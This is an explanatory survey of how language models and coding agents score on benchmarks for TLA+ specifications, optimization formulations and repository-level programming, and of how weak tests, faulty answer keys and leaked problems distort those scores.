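These conformance scores are not comparable with the 7.69% from 2025. The team now cuts each recording into single transitions (a state, an action and the next state) and tests them separately, so one mismatch no longer affects the rest of a recording. The 46% is also an average over all eleven systems, including the simple locks. On the complex distributed systems, specifications that ran at all typically scored between 10% and 50% on conformance and invariants.

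An overall score can make a poor specification look better than it is. The SysMoBench project weights syntax and execution at 15% each, and conformance and invariants at 35% each. A specification that compiles and runs perfectly but matches nothing in the real system would still score 30%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 25% overall on two of the distributed systems, Redis Raft and Xline's CURP.

SIGOPS explains two errors in detail, both from a Claude Sonnet specification of ZooKeeper, a service that helps distributed systems coordinate their work. ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader by exchanging votes. Each server stores the votes it receives in a table with one entry per sender, so a new vote from the same sender overwrites the old one. The specification instead added each vote to a set:

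```
recvVotes' = recvVotes ∪ {newVote}
```

The mark ' stands for the value after the step, and ∪ combines two sets, so the old vote stays in the set. Suppose there are five servers and a candidate needs three votes. Servers 1, 2 and 3 vote for server 4, but server 2 switches its vote to server 5. Server 4 now has two votes in the real system and has not won, but it has three and wins if the specification counts every vote in the set. Formal-methods textbooks commonly collect all votes as evidence, but this is wrong for ZooKeeper.

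The second error made the specification too strict. Every server keeps a counter for the current election round. When a real server in round 1 receives a message from round 2, it first moves its counter to 2 and then processes the message. The specification combined these steps into one action and allowed it only if the message's round was no later than the server's own, so a server could never process a message from a later round, which real servers do in every election.

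Neither error makes a specification invalid or stops it from running. A reader who knew only how elections usually work could take either one for a description of ZooKeeper. SIGOPS attributes both kinds of error to textbook templates but gives examples rather than a count, so the share of failures that templates caused is unclear.

### Coding agents and Specula

The average scores are for language models given the code in a prompt. Coding agents, which can explore a codebase and test their work, seem to do much better. According to SIGOPS, Claude Code and Codex can read a repository, decide what to specify and carry out the whole process on their own. The team's specialised agent, Specula, achieves full conformance and invariant scores on all current SysMoBench tasks.

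The statement-by-statement translator in the 2025 tests was an early version of Specula, and it reached 15.38% on Etcd Raft with Claude Sonnet 4. The scoring has since changed, but the improvement is too large for that to be the main reason. Textbook errors are therefore avoidable, and a language model's low score when answering from a prompt does not predict how an agent will do.

A full score is still limited evidence. The same team built both the benchmark and the agent. The conformance check covers only recorded behaviour, and in one run an action of an Asterinas lock never occurred. The check also reduces a server's log to its length and the term (election period) of its last entry, which can hide errors involving earlier entries. The largest system in the benchmark has 5,360 lines, while the database MongoDB has half a million, according to emptysqua.re.

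### Specifications from plain descriptions

In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) gave language models the explanatory comments from 26 specifications in a public collection of TLA+ examples, with no source code, and asked them to write the specifications. The collection includes famous protocols and puzzles, so recall should have helped.

GPT-5 did best among the five commercial language models, all from 2024 or 2025. All 26 of its specifications had valid syntax, but only 7 (26.9%) passed TLC. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 24 specifications with valid syntax, of which 3 passed.

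The gap between syntax and model checking resembles the one in SysMoBench but is weaker evidence. With the same style of prompt, no specification from the 25 open-weight language models passed TLC, and the researchers attribute 97% of those failures to problems in the test environment, such as missing files. Some of GPT-5's failures may have had the same cause. The paper's headline figure of 8.6% comes from the open-weight language models with a different prompt. Even a pass does not show that a specification describes the intended system, because there was no real software to compare it with.

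The open-weight language models often made syntax errors, such as adding semicolons, as in C or Java, or using mathematical symbols that the TLA+ parser rejected. Models specialised in programming did particularly badly. CodeLlama wrote at most 5 valid specifications out of 26 with any prompt, while the general-purpose Qwen3-30B reached 23. Bisharat and colleagues think the models carried over patterns from common programming languages because only a few hundred TLA+ modules are public. If so, these errors resemble the ones models make when they apply patterns from one protocol to another.

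The models' recall was rarely word for word. In 1,300 runs, open-weight language models had to fill in a missing part of a public specification, and only one reproduced the original exactly.

### Why inductive invariants are hard to find

TLC can check a spinlock with two or three threads, but a mathematical proof can cover any number of threads. The usual method is to show that a property holds at the start and that no action can make it false. Such a property is called an inductive invariant.

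The rule that at most one thread holds the lock is true of the spinlock, but it is not inductive. The rule is satisfied in a state where thread 1 holds the lock, thread 2 is trying to acquire it, and the lock variable wrongly has the value "free". Acquire then lets thread 2 take the lock as well, which breaks the rule. The system can never reach that first state, but the rule alone does not exclude it.

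The proof therefore needs a second fact: when the lock is free, no thread holds it. Together, the two facts survive every action:

- StartLock changes neither the lock nor who holds it.
- Acquire gives a thread the lock only when it is free, so no other thread can be holding it.
- Unlock frees the lock, and the thread that held it was the only one.

Finding the missing fact is the hard step, because the original rule contains no hint of what it might be. In a large system, a proof may need many such facts about stored data and messages in transit. Each fact must also remain true after every action, and proving that it does often requires another fact.

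*TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can write such proofs for specifications of real systems and protocols. In one task, on Etcd Raft, the agent had to prove that two servers can never both be leader in the same term. The extra facts are that every leader has votes from a majority and that each server votes for only one candidate per term. Any two majorities share at least one server, and that server can vote for only one candidate, so a term cannot have two leaders.

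The benchmark, published in November 2026, contains 265 properties from 95 specifications. The researchers tested four OpenAI language models on the 70 properties in its current set of hard problems. Each model worked as an agent in Codex and could use TLC and a proof checker. GPT-6.1 Sol did best, proving 31 properties (44.3%) in at least one of three runs, and GPT-6 Astra proved 30.

The results varied greatly between specifications. Of Sol's 31 successes, 20 came from two specifications. It proved all 15 properties of FLASH, a protocol that keeps copies of data consistent across processors, and all 5 of a data structure called OpenAddressing. In Etcd Raft, it proved the rule about leaders, but not that data stays saved once the servers have agreed on it. It proved none of the 18 properties of ZooKeeper.

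Half of the ZooKeeper properties concern the protocol and half concern the implementation. In the protocol, a server that has fallen behind copies the leader's entire log. In the implementation, the leader may send only the missing entries, tell the server to delete conflicting ones, or send a snapshot of the data. A proof about the implementation has to cover all these cases. But Sol also failed on the simpler version, so its results do not show how much the added detail matters.

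Of the 2,068 failed attempts, 1,455 were incomplete proofs, often because the agent had not found strong enough invariants. In another 537, the agent passed the whole problem to an automatic prover without breaking it down.

The choice of invariant could matter more than the amount of work. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote about 13,000 lines trying to prove two properties of ZooKeeper's leaders and proved neither. GPT-6 Astra proved both after finding a simpler way to describe the system. It treated both stored votes and acknowledgements still in transit as claims of support for a leader, so one argument covered many different actions.

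Sol's 44.3% is lower than the share of all the properties that agents can prove, because the researchers remove properties from the test set when they become too easy. Agents have already proved most of the 195 properties outside the test set. If they had proved all 195, Sol's 31 would bring the total to 226 of 265, or 85%.

Recall of existing proofs cannot explain all these successes either. The earlier results include 33 properties of software such as database logs and queues for which Cheng and colleagues list no previous proof in any form. The researchers also found 46 problems in the specifications while preparing the tasks. In one case, an agent found that a specification of MongoDB allowed a single transaction to read data from two different points in time. The earlier checks had used only one router, a server that passes on requests, and the problem could occur only with two.

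### Business problems that resemble textbook ones

*Opti-Agent-Bench*, an optimization benchmark, is designed to test for template recall. Its tasks describe business problems in everyday language, and each has at least one feature that makes the obvious textbook formulation fail.

One task is about a company that cuts lengths of material from rolls to fill customer orders, which arrive throughout the day. The company's first priority is to fill every order on time, followed by avoiding substitute materials, moving rolls as little as possible and, last, reducing waste. The task looks like the cutting stock problem, but that classic exercise assumes that all the orders are known in advance and aims to waste as little material as possible.

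The workshop normally holds only three rolls, and bringing one from storage takes 30 minutes. The company must cut a morning order within 70 minutes, so it can wait up to 40 minutes before fetching a roll. For orders after noon, the limit is 50 minutes, so it can wait only 20. If three orders for the same material arrive within 20 minutes, the company may be able to fill them all by fetching one roll. A program that handles each order immediately may make three trips. The benchmark's designers say such programs often need two to three times as many trips as ones that wait.

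Five language models worked on the tasks as agents, with several rounds of revision. The best, Claude Sonnet 4, scored about 2.9 out of 5 overall but only about 1.65 for the correctness of its formulations. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 2 overall, and the other two around 1 or less. All five scored higher for writing code that matched their own formulation than for getting the formulation right. Template recall would produce this pattern, because an agent that recalls the wrong textbook problem can still implement it faithfully.

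The benchmark has no matching tasks without traps, so the scores do not prove that the traps caused the failures. The scores also depend partly on the method the agent uses. In one task, the agent splits 12 engineers into two teams, and a program that tries every split finds the best answer. That program can earn at most 2 out of 5 for the correctness of its formulation, because higher scores require a more advanced technique that would also work for large companies. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged about 40% of the scoring items.

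### The same problem with less convenient data

A textbook problem usually states every number that the formulation needs. *NLData2Opt* makes the comparison more controlled by keeping the problem's optimal value the same while making the language model find or work out some of the numbers. For example, instead of a profit of $5 per product, the new version may give a price of $15 and a cost of $10. In other versions, the model has to predict a missing number from past values or ignore irrelevant columns.

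The problems come from two existing benchmarks: NLP4LP and MAMO, which has an easy and a complex part. The score is 1 if the program finds the correct best value and falls in proportion to the error, so a value that is 10% off scores 0.9. A program that does not run scores 0. Claude Opus 4.6 had one attempt at each problem, without feedback:

| Form of the data | NLP4LP | MAMO-Easy | MAMO-Complex |
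|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the text | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Numbers in separate tables | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Tables, some numbers to derive | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Same, with irrelevant columns | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Tables, one number to predict | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Moving the numbers into tables made little difference on two of the three sets. Requiring some of the numbers to be derived lowered the score on all three, by 0.14 to 0.31 compared with ordinary tables. The arithmetic is easy, so the difficulty seems to come from combining it with the formulation. On a sample of the prediction problems, giving Claude the true values instead of its own predictions hardly changed its scores.

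One common mistake was to treat the parts of a total as separate requirements. Suppose a school has to provide lunch for 150 boys and 150 girls. A formulation might use the same variable for both groups and require it to be at least 150 for the boys and at least 150 for the girls. It would then accept 150 lunches instead of 300.

Many of these mistakes produced programs that ran but gave the wrong answer. Across all the language models and methods, the share of programs that ran fell only from 45% with ordinary tables to 42% when some numbers had to be derived, while the share with exactly the right value fell from 22% to 8%. Some of this drop may come from the benchmark itself, because language models rewrote the problems and automatic checks may have missed some of their errors.

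## Code that depends on other code

Most functions in a working program use code from other files, and code in other files uses them. A new function has to work with that code, but the self-contained exercises in HumanEval hardly test this.

### A function that breaks its caller

Suppose an online shop asks a language model for a function that finds a customer by email address. The model writes the first piece of code below. The shop's checkout program, in another file, already contains the second piece.

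```
# customers.py (new)
def find_customer(email):
    for customer in all_customers:
        if customer.email == email:
            return customer
    return None

# checkout.py (existing)
try:
    customer = find_customer(email)
except CustomerNotFound:
    customer = create_customer(email)
send_receipt(customer.email)
```

The new function returns None (Python's value for "nothing") for an unknown address. This looks right, and many Python programmers would do the same, but the checkout code expects a CustomerNotFound error, which it handles by creating an account. Without that error, the checkout creates no account. It then tries to read the email address of None, and the program stops with an AttributeError because None has no such data. Existing customers can still buy things, so a quick trial might not reveal the fault. A test of the function on its own might even require it to return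 None.

By convention, this shop's code raises an error when a record is missing, and the language model could not have known that from the request alone. It also could not have known which types the code uses. If the shop stores email addresses as objects instead of plain text, the comparison in the new function may never succeed.

Inherited behaviour can also cause errors. In Python, a class combines data with the functions that work on it (its methods), and it can inherit methods from a more general class. Suppose the shop has a general class for records, with a method that saves a record and logs the change. If a language model writes a customer class that inherits from it but has its own save method, that method replaces the inherited one, and changes to customer records are no longer logged unless the new method also calls the old one.

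A language model can make such mistakes because the other files were not in its input, or because they were and it did not take them into account. Adding the files to the input would fix only the first problem.

### Real classes without their surroundings

ClassEval, a 2023 benchmark, consists of 100 hand-written Python classes that need little outside code. In *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025), Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab compared it with real software by building RealClassEval from 400 classes in open-source GitHub projects. They tested seven language models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick.

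Each prompt contained a skeleton of the class, with its name, the names and inputs of its methods, and their documentation. The language model had to write the code for each method. A program called Pynguin generated tests from the original code, and the score was the average share of tests that a class passed. The seven language models scored 84% to 89% on ClassEval and 25% to 34% on the real classes. Even this scoring is lenient, because a class that passes nine tests out of ten scores 90% but may still break the program around it.

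Half of the real classes came from CodeSearchNet, a 2019 collection of public code often used to train language models. The other half came from projects that started after March 2025, too late to be in the training data. If the models had relied on memory, they should have done better on the older half, but scores on the two halves were nearly equal. Only GPT-OSS showed a statistically significant difference, and it did slightly better on the newer classes. The older classes were also shorter, averaging 74 lines against 188, which should have made them easier if anything. This is good evidence that memory did not help much, but it is not conclusive, because CodeSearchNet contains separate functions, not complete classes, and the researchers could not confirm what each model had trained on.

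Documentation made little difference. Without any documentation, scores fell by 0.4 to 3.1 percentage points, and none of these drops was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

They also tried retrieval, which means searching for relevant material and adding it to the prompt. For each newer class, they added the full code of the two most similar older ones. This raised scores by 4.3 points on average when the documentation was incomplete and by 1.6 points when it was complete. The examples came from other projects, so they could show what such a class usually looks like but not what the rest of its own project contained. Sometimes the language models copied too much from the examples. For the three language models whose errors changed most, total errors fell by 13%, but errors from importing unavailable code rose from 2 to 7.

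The kinds of error differed sharply between the two benchmarks. The table shows the share of all errors on each set of classes:

| Error | Usual meaning | ClassEval | Older real classes | Newer real classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssertionError | The result differs from the one the test expects | 71.8% | 5.3% | 17.6% |
| AttributeError | An object lacks the requested data or method | 2.1% | 49.4% | 45.7% |
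| TypeError | A value is of the wrong kind, or a function gets the wrong inputs | 2.3% | 22.1% | 23.8% |
| NameError | The code uses an undefined name | 14.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Faulty code for ClassEval usually ran but gave a wrong result, while faulty code for the real classes usually stopped with an error like the one in the checkout example.

The tests themselves may have caused some of these errors. A skeleton without method bodies does not show what names the original class uses for its stored data. If a test reads `customer.address` and the language model has called the same data `customer.location`, the test fails even if the class works. The tests also probably missed some real faults, because they exercised only 59% of the branches in the real code, compared with 93% in ClassEval.

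None of the language models saw any other file from the project. Rahman and colleagues tried to estimate how much this mattered by comparing classes that have few links to other classes with classes that have many. The gap between ClassEval and the real classes was only slightly larger for classes with many links. This suggests that the links are not the main cause, but the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate a lack of ability from a lack of context, because the models were not shown the surrounding code for any class in the study.

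On RepoClassBench, a 2024 benchmark, language models initially scored 24% to 34%. Their scores rose by 40 to 54 points when they had special tools for looking things up in the project and could revise their code. This shows that low scores on real classes can be raised, but it does not measure the value of information alone, because the tools also provided feedback.

### Supplying the missing code

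In *PolyCodeEval*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of surrounding code more directly. They took 58 open-source projects in Python, Java, JavaScript, Go and C++, removed functions, files or all of the code, and had AI systems write the missing parts. An answer counted as correct only if the project built (the code could be turned into a program that runs) and passed all the relevant tests.

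The benchmark includes 2,324 single functions with an average of 29 lines. In the simplest set-up, the language model received a description of the function, its inputs and outputs, and some information about related interfaces. Three other methods also added code from the rest of the project:

| Method | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 48.8% | 40.4% | 50.7% |
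| AlignCoder | 50.3% | 59.4% | 36.7% |
| HCP | 68.9% | 43.2% | 56.0% |
| RepoCoder | 71.7% | 58.7% | 65.9% |

RepoCoder, the oldest and simplest of the three, searches the project for similar code and has the language model write a draft. It then uses the draft to search again before the model writes the final version. With GPT-5.4, this cut the failure rate by 45%, from 51.2% to 28.3%. Close to half of the failures therefore seem to have happened because the prompt lacked information that was in the project, although writing a draft first may also have helped. The share of functions that built rose by about 22 points, almost as much as the share that were fully correct. This fits the idea that the search mainly supplied the right names, types and imports.

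The remaining 28.3% is an upper limit on the failures caused by a lack of ability, since the search may have missed useful code and some descriptions may have been incomplete. More context did not always help. DeepSeek-V4 Pro did worse with AlignCoder, which tries to match the search to the purpose of the function, than with no search at all. Most of that loss came from JavaScript, which AlignCoder's search component had not been trained on. Running the full set of functions with GPT-5.4 cost $370 with RepoCoder, compared with $46 with the description alone.

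In another comparison, language models wrote 1,891 functions twice, once alone and once as part of a complete file. For the complete file, the prompt outlined the file and described its other functions. The researchers then put each function back into the original project and tested it separately. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 50.1% when it wrote the functions alone to 55.0% when it wrote the whole file, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 40.2% to 51.6%. The models did better on the larger task because its prompt gave them more information.

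GPT-5.4 got 55.3% of the 150 complete files entirely right in a single attempt, although they averaged 898 lines and about 13 functions each. If each function had independently had a 55% chance of being right, a file of 13 would have been entirely correct less than once in 1,000 attempts, and a file of three only 17% of the time. Failures must therefore have occurred together. A single wrong import can stop a whole project from building, while a language model that fits a file correctly into the project may get all of it right.

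Agents could look through the project before writing the file. Codex, using GPT-5.4, got 76.7% of the files right, 21 percentage points more than the same language model without tools. Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 56.7%, about the same as Sonnet alone. In 20 of its 150 runs, Claude Code crashed or exceeded the ten-minute limit and left nothing to test. In others, it had access to the right files but still confused types or called methods that did not exist.

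### The same behaviour in more complicated code

Real code also tends to have a more complicated structure than the code in exercises. Chen, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026) tested the effect of structure on its own in *Narrowing the Complexity Gap in the Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Their tool, GeneBench, rewrites the Python programs in existing benchmarks to do the same thing in a more complicated way. This is closer to a controlled experiment than comparing two unrelated benchmarks.

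GeneBench rewrites programs using 22 kinds of change, such as nesting one loop inside another, moving part of a function to a separate file, running a step in its own thread, or adding calls to software libraries. It applies these changes in many combinations and keeps versions that are more complex but still readable and that pass the original tests. In one case, the original program edits a short piece of text and capitalises its last letter. The new version produces the same text, but it adds a second file, an extra thread, and a statistical test whose result it never uses.

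The researchers gave 13 language models four kinds of task: repairing a bug, translating a program from Python to Java, predicting a program's output from its input, and predicting an input from its output. In the repair tasks, they put the same bugs into both versions of a program. Scores fell by 14.9% to 60.5% on the more complicated versions, and by 35.2% on average. These are relative drops, so an average drop would lower a score of 80% to 52%.

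Since the programs' behaviour did not change, the added structure must have caused the drop. Some of that structure is artificial, though. Programmers seldom run a statistical test and ignore the result, and a language model may waste effort working out what the test is for. Familiarity also matters. After further training on rewritten programs, language models still did worse on new ones, but by only 17% on average. The tasks also involved reading and changing existing code rather than writing it from a description, and most of the language models were old, such as CodeLlama and GPT-4o.

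Even the rewritten programs were far simpler than real code. Chen and colleagues compared them with classes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real Python projects, on seven measures, including the number of possible paths through the code and the number of links to other classes. On their scale, a program scores 1 if it matches or exceeds the SWE-bench average on every measure. Rewriting raised the average score from 0.04 to 0.16 for HumanEval and from 0.16 to 0.28 for ClassEval. Before the rewriting, none of the four benchmarks they used had any links between classes.

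### Whole projects

When a language model writes a whole project, its files must fit together, even though there is no existing code for them to fit. *RealBench* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 61 Python projects that appeared on GitHub after November 2024. Six language models from 2024 and 2025 received a description of each project and design diagrams showing its classes, its methods and the connections between them. The models had no tools and could not run their code.

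DeepSeek-V3 had the best average score, passing 19.4% of tests, compared with 91.5% on HumanEval. The next table shows averages for all six language models. The models wrote the project all at once in one set-up and one file at a time in the other. The second column gives the share of functions and methods that use no other code from the project.

| Lines of code | Functions that stand alone | Tests passed, all at once | Tests passed, file by file |
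|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 70.6% | 25.5% | 21.8% |
| 500 to 1,000 | 36.9% | 7.3% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 45.2% | 16.4% | 23.9% |
| Over 2,000 | 26.2% | 5.8% | 13.4% |

Scores do not fall steadily with size, since projects of 1,000 to 2,000 lines had better results than those half as long. When the language models wrote everything at once, the size groups with a larger share of standalone functions always scored higher. Four groups are too few to prove that dependence matters more than size, and the match is weaker for the file-by-file results, but we would expect this pattern if connections between functions cause many of the failures.

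Li and colleagues describe some errors of this kind. In one project, the original function for reading a file had an optional size limit, `max_size_mb`, with a default of 10. The language model called it `max_size` and left out the default, so any code that used the old name or relied on the default would fail. In another project, two files each tried to load the other first, so the program could not start.

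Removing the class diagrams from the prompts cut the file-by-file average from about 16% of tests passed to about 4%. Much of this drop was unavoidable, because the tests call functions by name and the diagrams contained many of the names.

Agents do much better at this kind of task. PolyCodeEval includes rewriting each of its 58 projects in full, at an average of 2,464 lines. Working from a description alone, Claude Code produced 43 projects that built, and these passed 91% of their tests on average. If the projects that didn't build are scored as zero, the average falls to about 67%, which is still more than three times the best RealBench score. The two benchmarks also differ in their projects, language models and tests, so the gap cannot be attributed to tools alone.

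Only 13 of the 58 projects (22.4%) passed every test. When Claude Code also received an outline of the original files and interfaces, this rose to 18 (31.0%), but the number that built successfully fell from 43 to 36. Codex showed the same pattern with slightly lower scores. An outline tells the agent which files and interfaces other code depends on, but it also adds requirements the agent can violate. Without one, the agent can choose its own file structure and make the parts consistent with each other.

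Whether 31% or 67% is the better summary depends on how the code will be used. A programmer who plans to finish the project by hand may be happy with code that passes most of its tests, but a company that wants to use the code without further work needs all of them to pass. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are older than models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so current agents may do considerably better on both measures.

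### Solving the parts and solving the whole

In *IndustryCode*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored the same work in parts and as a whole. They collected code that professionals had used in fields such as finance, chemical engineering and mining, made the problems harder by hand, and divided 125 main problems into 579 sub-problems. One main problem is to build a trading system, with sub-problems of calculating moving averages of prices, turning them into buy or sell signals, and testing the strategy on past data.

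The language models solved the sub-problems in order, and each prompt included the code they had written so far. The overall scores are averages over Python, C++, MATLAB and Stata.

| Language model | Sub-problems, overall | Main problems, overall | Sub-problems, Python | Main problems, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.1% | 42.5% | 61.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.4% | 41.2% | 59.7% | 41.3% |
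| Qwen3-Max | 55.9% | 32.5% | 56.6% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.4% | 32.4% | 48.5% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 48.1% | 18.9% | 48.5% | 27.0% |

A main problem has 4.6 sub-problems on average. If Claude Opus 4.5 had an independent 68.1% chance of solving each one, it would solve only about 17% of the main problems completely. It solved 42.5%, so its failures were concentrated in certain problems, just as GPT-5.4's failures were concentrated in certain files. This concentration is probably due in part to wide differences in difficulty between fields. The average success rate on sub-problems across all the language models was 62% in finance and business but 34% in semiconductors and microelectronics.

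The overall scores weight each programming language equally, and Stata has only three main problems, so a few Stata results can shift them considerably. GPT-5.2 scores 13.5 points higher overall than GPT-5.1 on main problems, with 12.5 of those points coming from Stata. The two models have identical scores on Python.

Zeng and colleagues attribute 33% of the failures to syntax errors, 30% to misunderstanding the question, and 20% to invented functions or other made-up details. The syntax errors are surprising, since Rahman and colleagues found none in RealClassEval. The difference may be partly because IndustryCode includes more specialised programming languages.

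### Small repairs in large projects

Programmers usually change an existing project instead of writing a new one. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for this work, contains 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem starts with an issue, which is a bug report or a request for a change. The AI system receives the issue and the project's code and must edit the code so that the project's tests pass. It usually has to find the relevant files first, because an issue often describes only what a user saw.

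SWE-bench has several successors. For SWE-bench Verified, professionals reviewed problems by hand and kept 500, because some of the original issues were unclear and some tests unfair. SWE-bench Multilingual adds projects in nine other programming languages.

SWE-bench gives an AI system the information that RealClassEval leaves out. An agent working on the online shop could search for every use of `find_customer`, read the checkout code and see that it expects an error. But the agent has to find the few relevant lines in a large codebase.

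The changes are mostly small. Yang and colleagues report an average of 33 lines, about the length of a single function in PolyCodeEval. A high score on SWE-bench is therefore good evidence that an agent can navigate a large project and make a small repair, but weaker evidence that it can add a major feature or write a new system. On PolyCodeEval, the best result was 71.7% for functions and 31.0% for whole projects, even though both sets of tasks came from the same 58 codebases.

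## Wrong answer keys, weak tests and leaked problems

Faulty tests, wrong answer keys and leaked problems can make the gap between small and large tasks look wider or narrower than it is, because some raise scores and others lower them.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

In 2023, Liu, Xia and colleagues released EvalPlus, which gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests. They had ChatGPT suggest unusual inputs, altered these automatically to produce many more, and compared each program's output with that of a reference solution. Many programs that had passed the original tests failed the new ones. The largest drop in pass rates ranged from 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on the number of attempts.

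Tests for large codebases have the same weakness. In SWE-bench, the programmers who made the original repair wrote the tests to check their own change, not every change that somebody else might make. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a library for building websites. The original repair converts a database password to text before passing it to another program, which accepts only text. The project's test used a password that was already text, so 25 AI-written repairs without the conversion passed. Those repairs would fail if the password were stored as a number.

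To find more such cases, Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 to write extra tests for the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Some ran lines of code that were connected to the repair but missed by the existing tests. For others, GPT-5 first wrote subtly wrong repairs that passed the existing tests, then wrote new tests to catch them.

The researchers ran the new tests on 11,041 repairs that had passed the original ones. The repairs came from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025. The new tests rejected 19.8% of the repairs, which lowered scores by 14.6 percentage points on average and changed every agent's place in the ranking. The leader dropped from 78.8% to 62.2% and finished fifth. When the researchers examined 100 of the rejected repairs by hand, they found wrong logic in 47 and incomplete fixes in another 35.

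New tests can also be too strict. Yu and colleagues found 53 problems where their new tests required details specific to the original repair, and they corrected those tests. Without strengthened tests for these problems, the average drop is 11.2 points.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) arrived at a smaller figure in an earlier study, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* They point out that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original repair changed. When they ran all of each project's tests on repairs from three agents, 7.8% of the passing repairs failed. They then had a language model look for inputs on which the agent's repair and the original behaved differently, and checked a sample of these cases by hand. They estimate that 11% of passing repairs were wrong, which raised scores by about 6 points. This estimate is cautious because they counted only repairs in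 the sample that were certainly incorrect.

Weak tests therefore raise scores by broadly similar amounts on small and large programming benchmarks. Harder problems do not necessarily have better tests. On 150 problems from SWE-bench Pro, which requires larger changes, the extra tests lowered scores by 16.5 points on average. That sample included only problems that at least one agent had passed, so the drop on the full benchmark would probably be smaller.

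Most optimization benchmarks check only the optimal value, so an incorrect formulation can pass. *Peering Inside the Black Box* (Refai and Ahmed, 2025) reports a formulation that reached exactly the right value with only half of the correct constraints.

### Tests that reject correct programs

OpenAI (2026), in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, describes an audit of 138 problems that its language model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

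- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the repair. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the problem description. A correct repair that uses any other name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description did not mention. One original repair fixed three bugs at once, but the description covers only one of them.
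- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

About 82 of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, or 16.4%, are faulty. If a repair could pass them only by luck, a perfect programmer would score about 84%.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public problems. A review by AI agents and a researcher confirmed 200 as broken (27.4% of the public problems), and a separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1%). In one problem, the description shows a single space before a vertical bar, but the tests require two. OpenAI now estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. Between 4.1% and 9.4% of the problems had tests that were too weak, a fault that does not lower scores.

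Overly strict tests are likely to affect large programming benchmarks more than small ones. A HumanEval problem states the function's name and inputs, so its tests can depend on few unstated details. Tests for a whole codebase can depend on any name or detail the original programmer happened to choose.

### Wrong answer keys in optimization benchmarks

For their 2025 survey, Xiao and colleagues had 11 experts look for errors in seven sets of optimization problems. At least three experts confirmed each error. Some descriptions contradicted themselves or left out a necessary limit, some had badly defined numbers that made the problem unsolvable, and some had the wrong answer in the key. The researchers removed the faulty problems and tested GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, on the rest:

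| Benchmark | Problems before cleaning | Faulty, at least | GPT-4o score after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | 289 | 26.4% | 61.2% |
| IndustryOR | 100 | 54.0% | 38.1% |
| MAMO-Easy | 652 | 8.1% | 70.3% |
| MAMO-Complex | 211 | 23.7% | 57.7% |
| ReSocratic | 605 | 16.0% | 48.4% |
| NLP4LP | 269 | 21.7% | 73.6% |
| ComplexOR | 37 | 24.3% | 42.9% |

Xiao and colleagues do not give GPT-4o's scores before cleaning, so the table does not show how much the faulty problems lowered those scores. But GPT-4o still failed more than a quarter of the problems in every cleaned set, so faulty problems were not the only cause of low scores.

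*OptiMind* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's scores before and after three benchmarks were corrected. A team of optimization experts reviewed each benchmark four times over a month. They found faults in 50% of IndustryOR, 51% of MAMO-Complex and 41% of OptMATH, and repaired the faulty problems, whereas Xiao and colleagues had removed them. Using the same method, GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open language model, scored 40% to 60% on the original versions and 70% to 90% on the corrected ones.

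Some answer keys contain simple errors. In one OptMATH problem, cities with spare medical supplies have to send three units to cities that need them. Two units can travel at a cost of 1 each and the third at a cost of 2, for a total of 4, but the answer key gives 6. Other problems leave out data. One lists the costs of two aircraft assignments, followed by "and so on".

Ambiguity is harder to correct. In one IndustryOR problem, a company earns £30 on each unit of product A, which takes 6 hours to make, and £10 on each unit of product B, which takes 3. The company has 40 hours a week and must make at least three times as many units of B as of A. A unit of A takes up four times as much storage space as a unit of B, and the company can store at most four units of A.

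The description does not say whether B shares the storage space or whether the company can make fractions of a unit. The highest possible profit depends on both:

| | A and B share the space | The limit applies only to A |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions allowed | £146.67 | £160 |
| Whole units only | £140 | £150 |

The original key was £146.67, and OptiMind changed it to £160. A language model that chose either of the other readings would be marked wrong under both keys, even if its formulation was sensible.

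Experts also disagree about how to correct these benchmarks. GPT-5 scored 82.7% on OptiMind's version of IndustryOR but only 66.7% to 69.7% on three versions that other teams had cleaned. The choice of version can reverse a ranking. On OptiMind's version of MAMO-Complex, GPT-5 scored 87.9% and SIRL-Gurobi32B, a system trained on optimization problems, scored 63.8%. On the 2025 survey's version, GPT-5 scored 65.8% and SIRL-Gurobi32B scored 83.1%.

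### Scores above the supposed maximum

If 54% of IndustryOR's problems have wrong keys, as the survey reports, and a correct answer never matches a wrong key, then a perfect system would score 46%. Yet the median score of the 14 systems that Li and colleagues tested was 60.7%, and Peran and colleagues list a best result of 57%.

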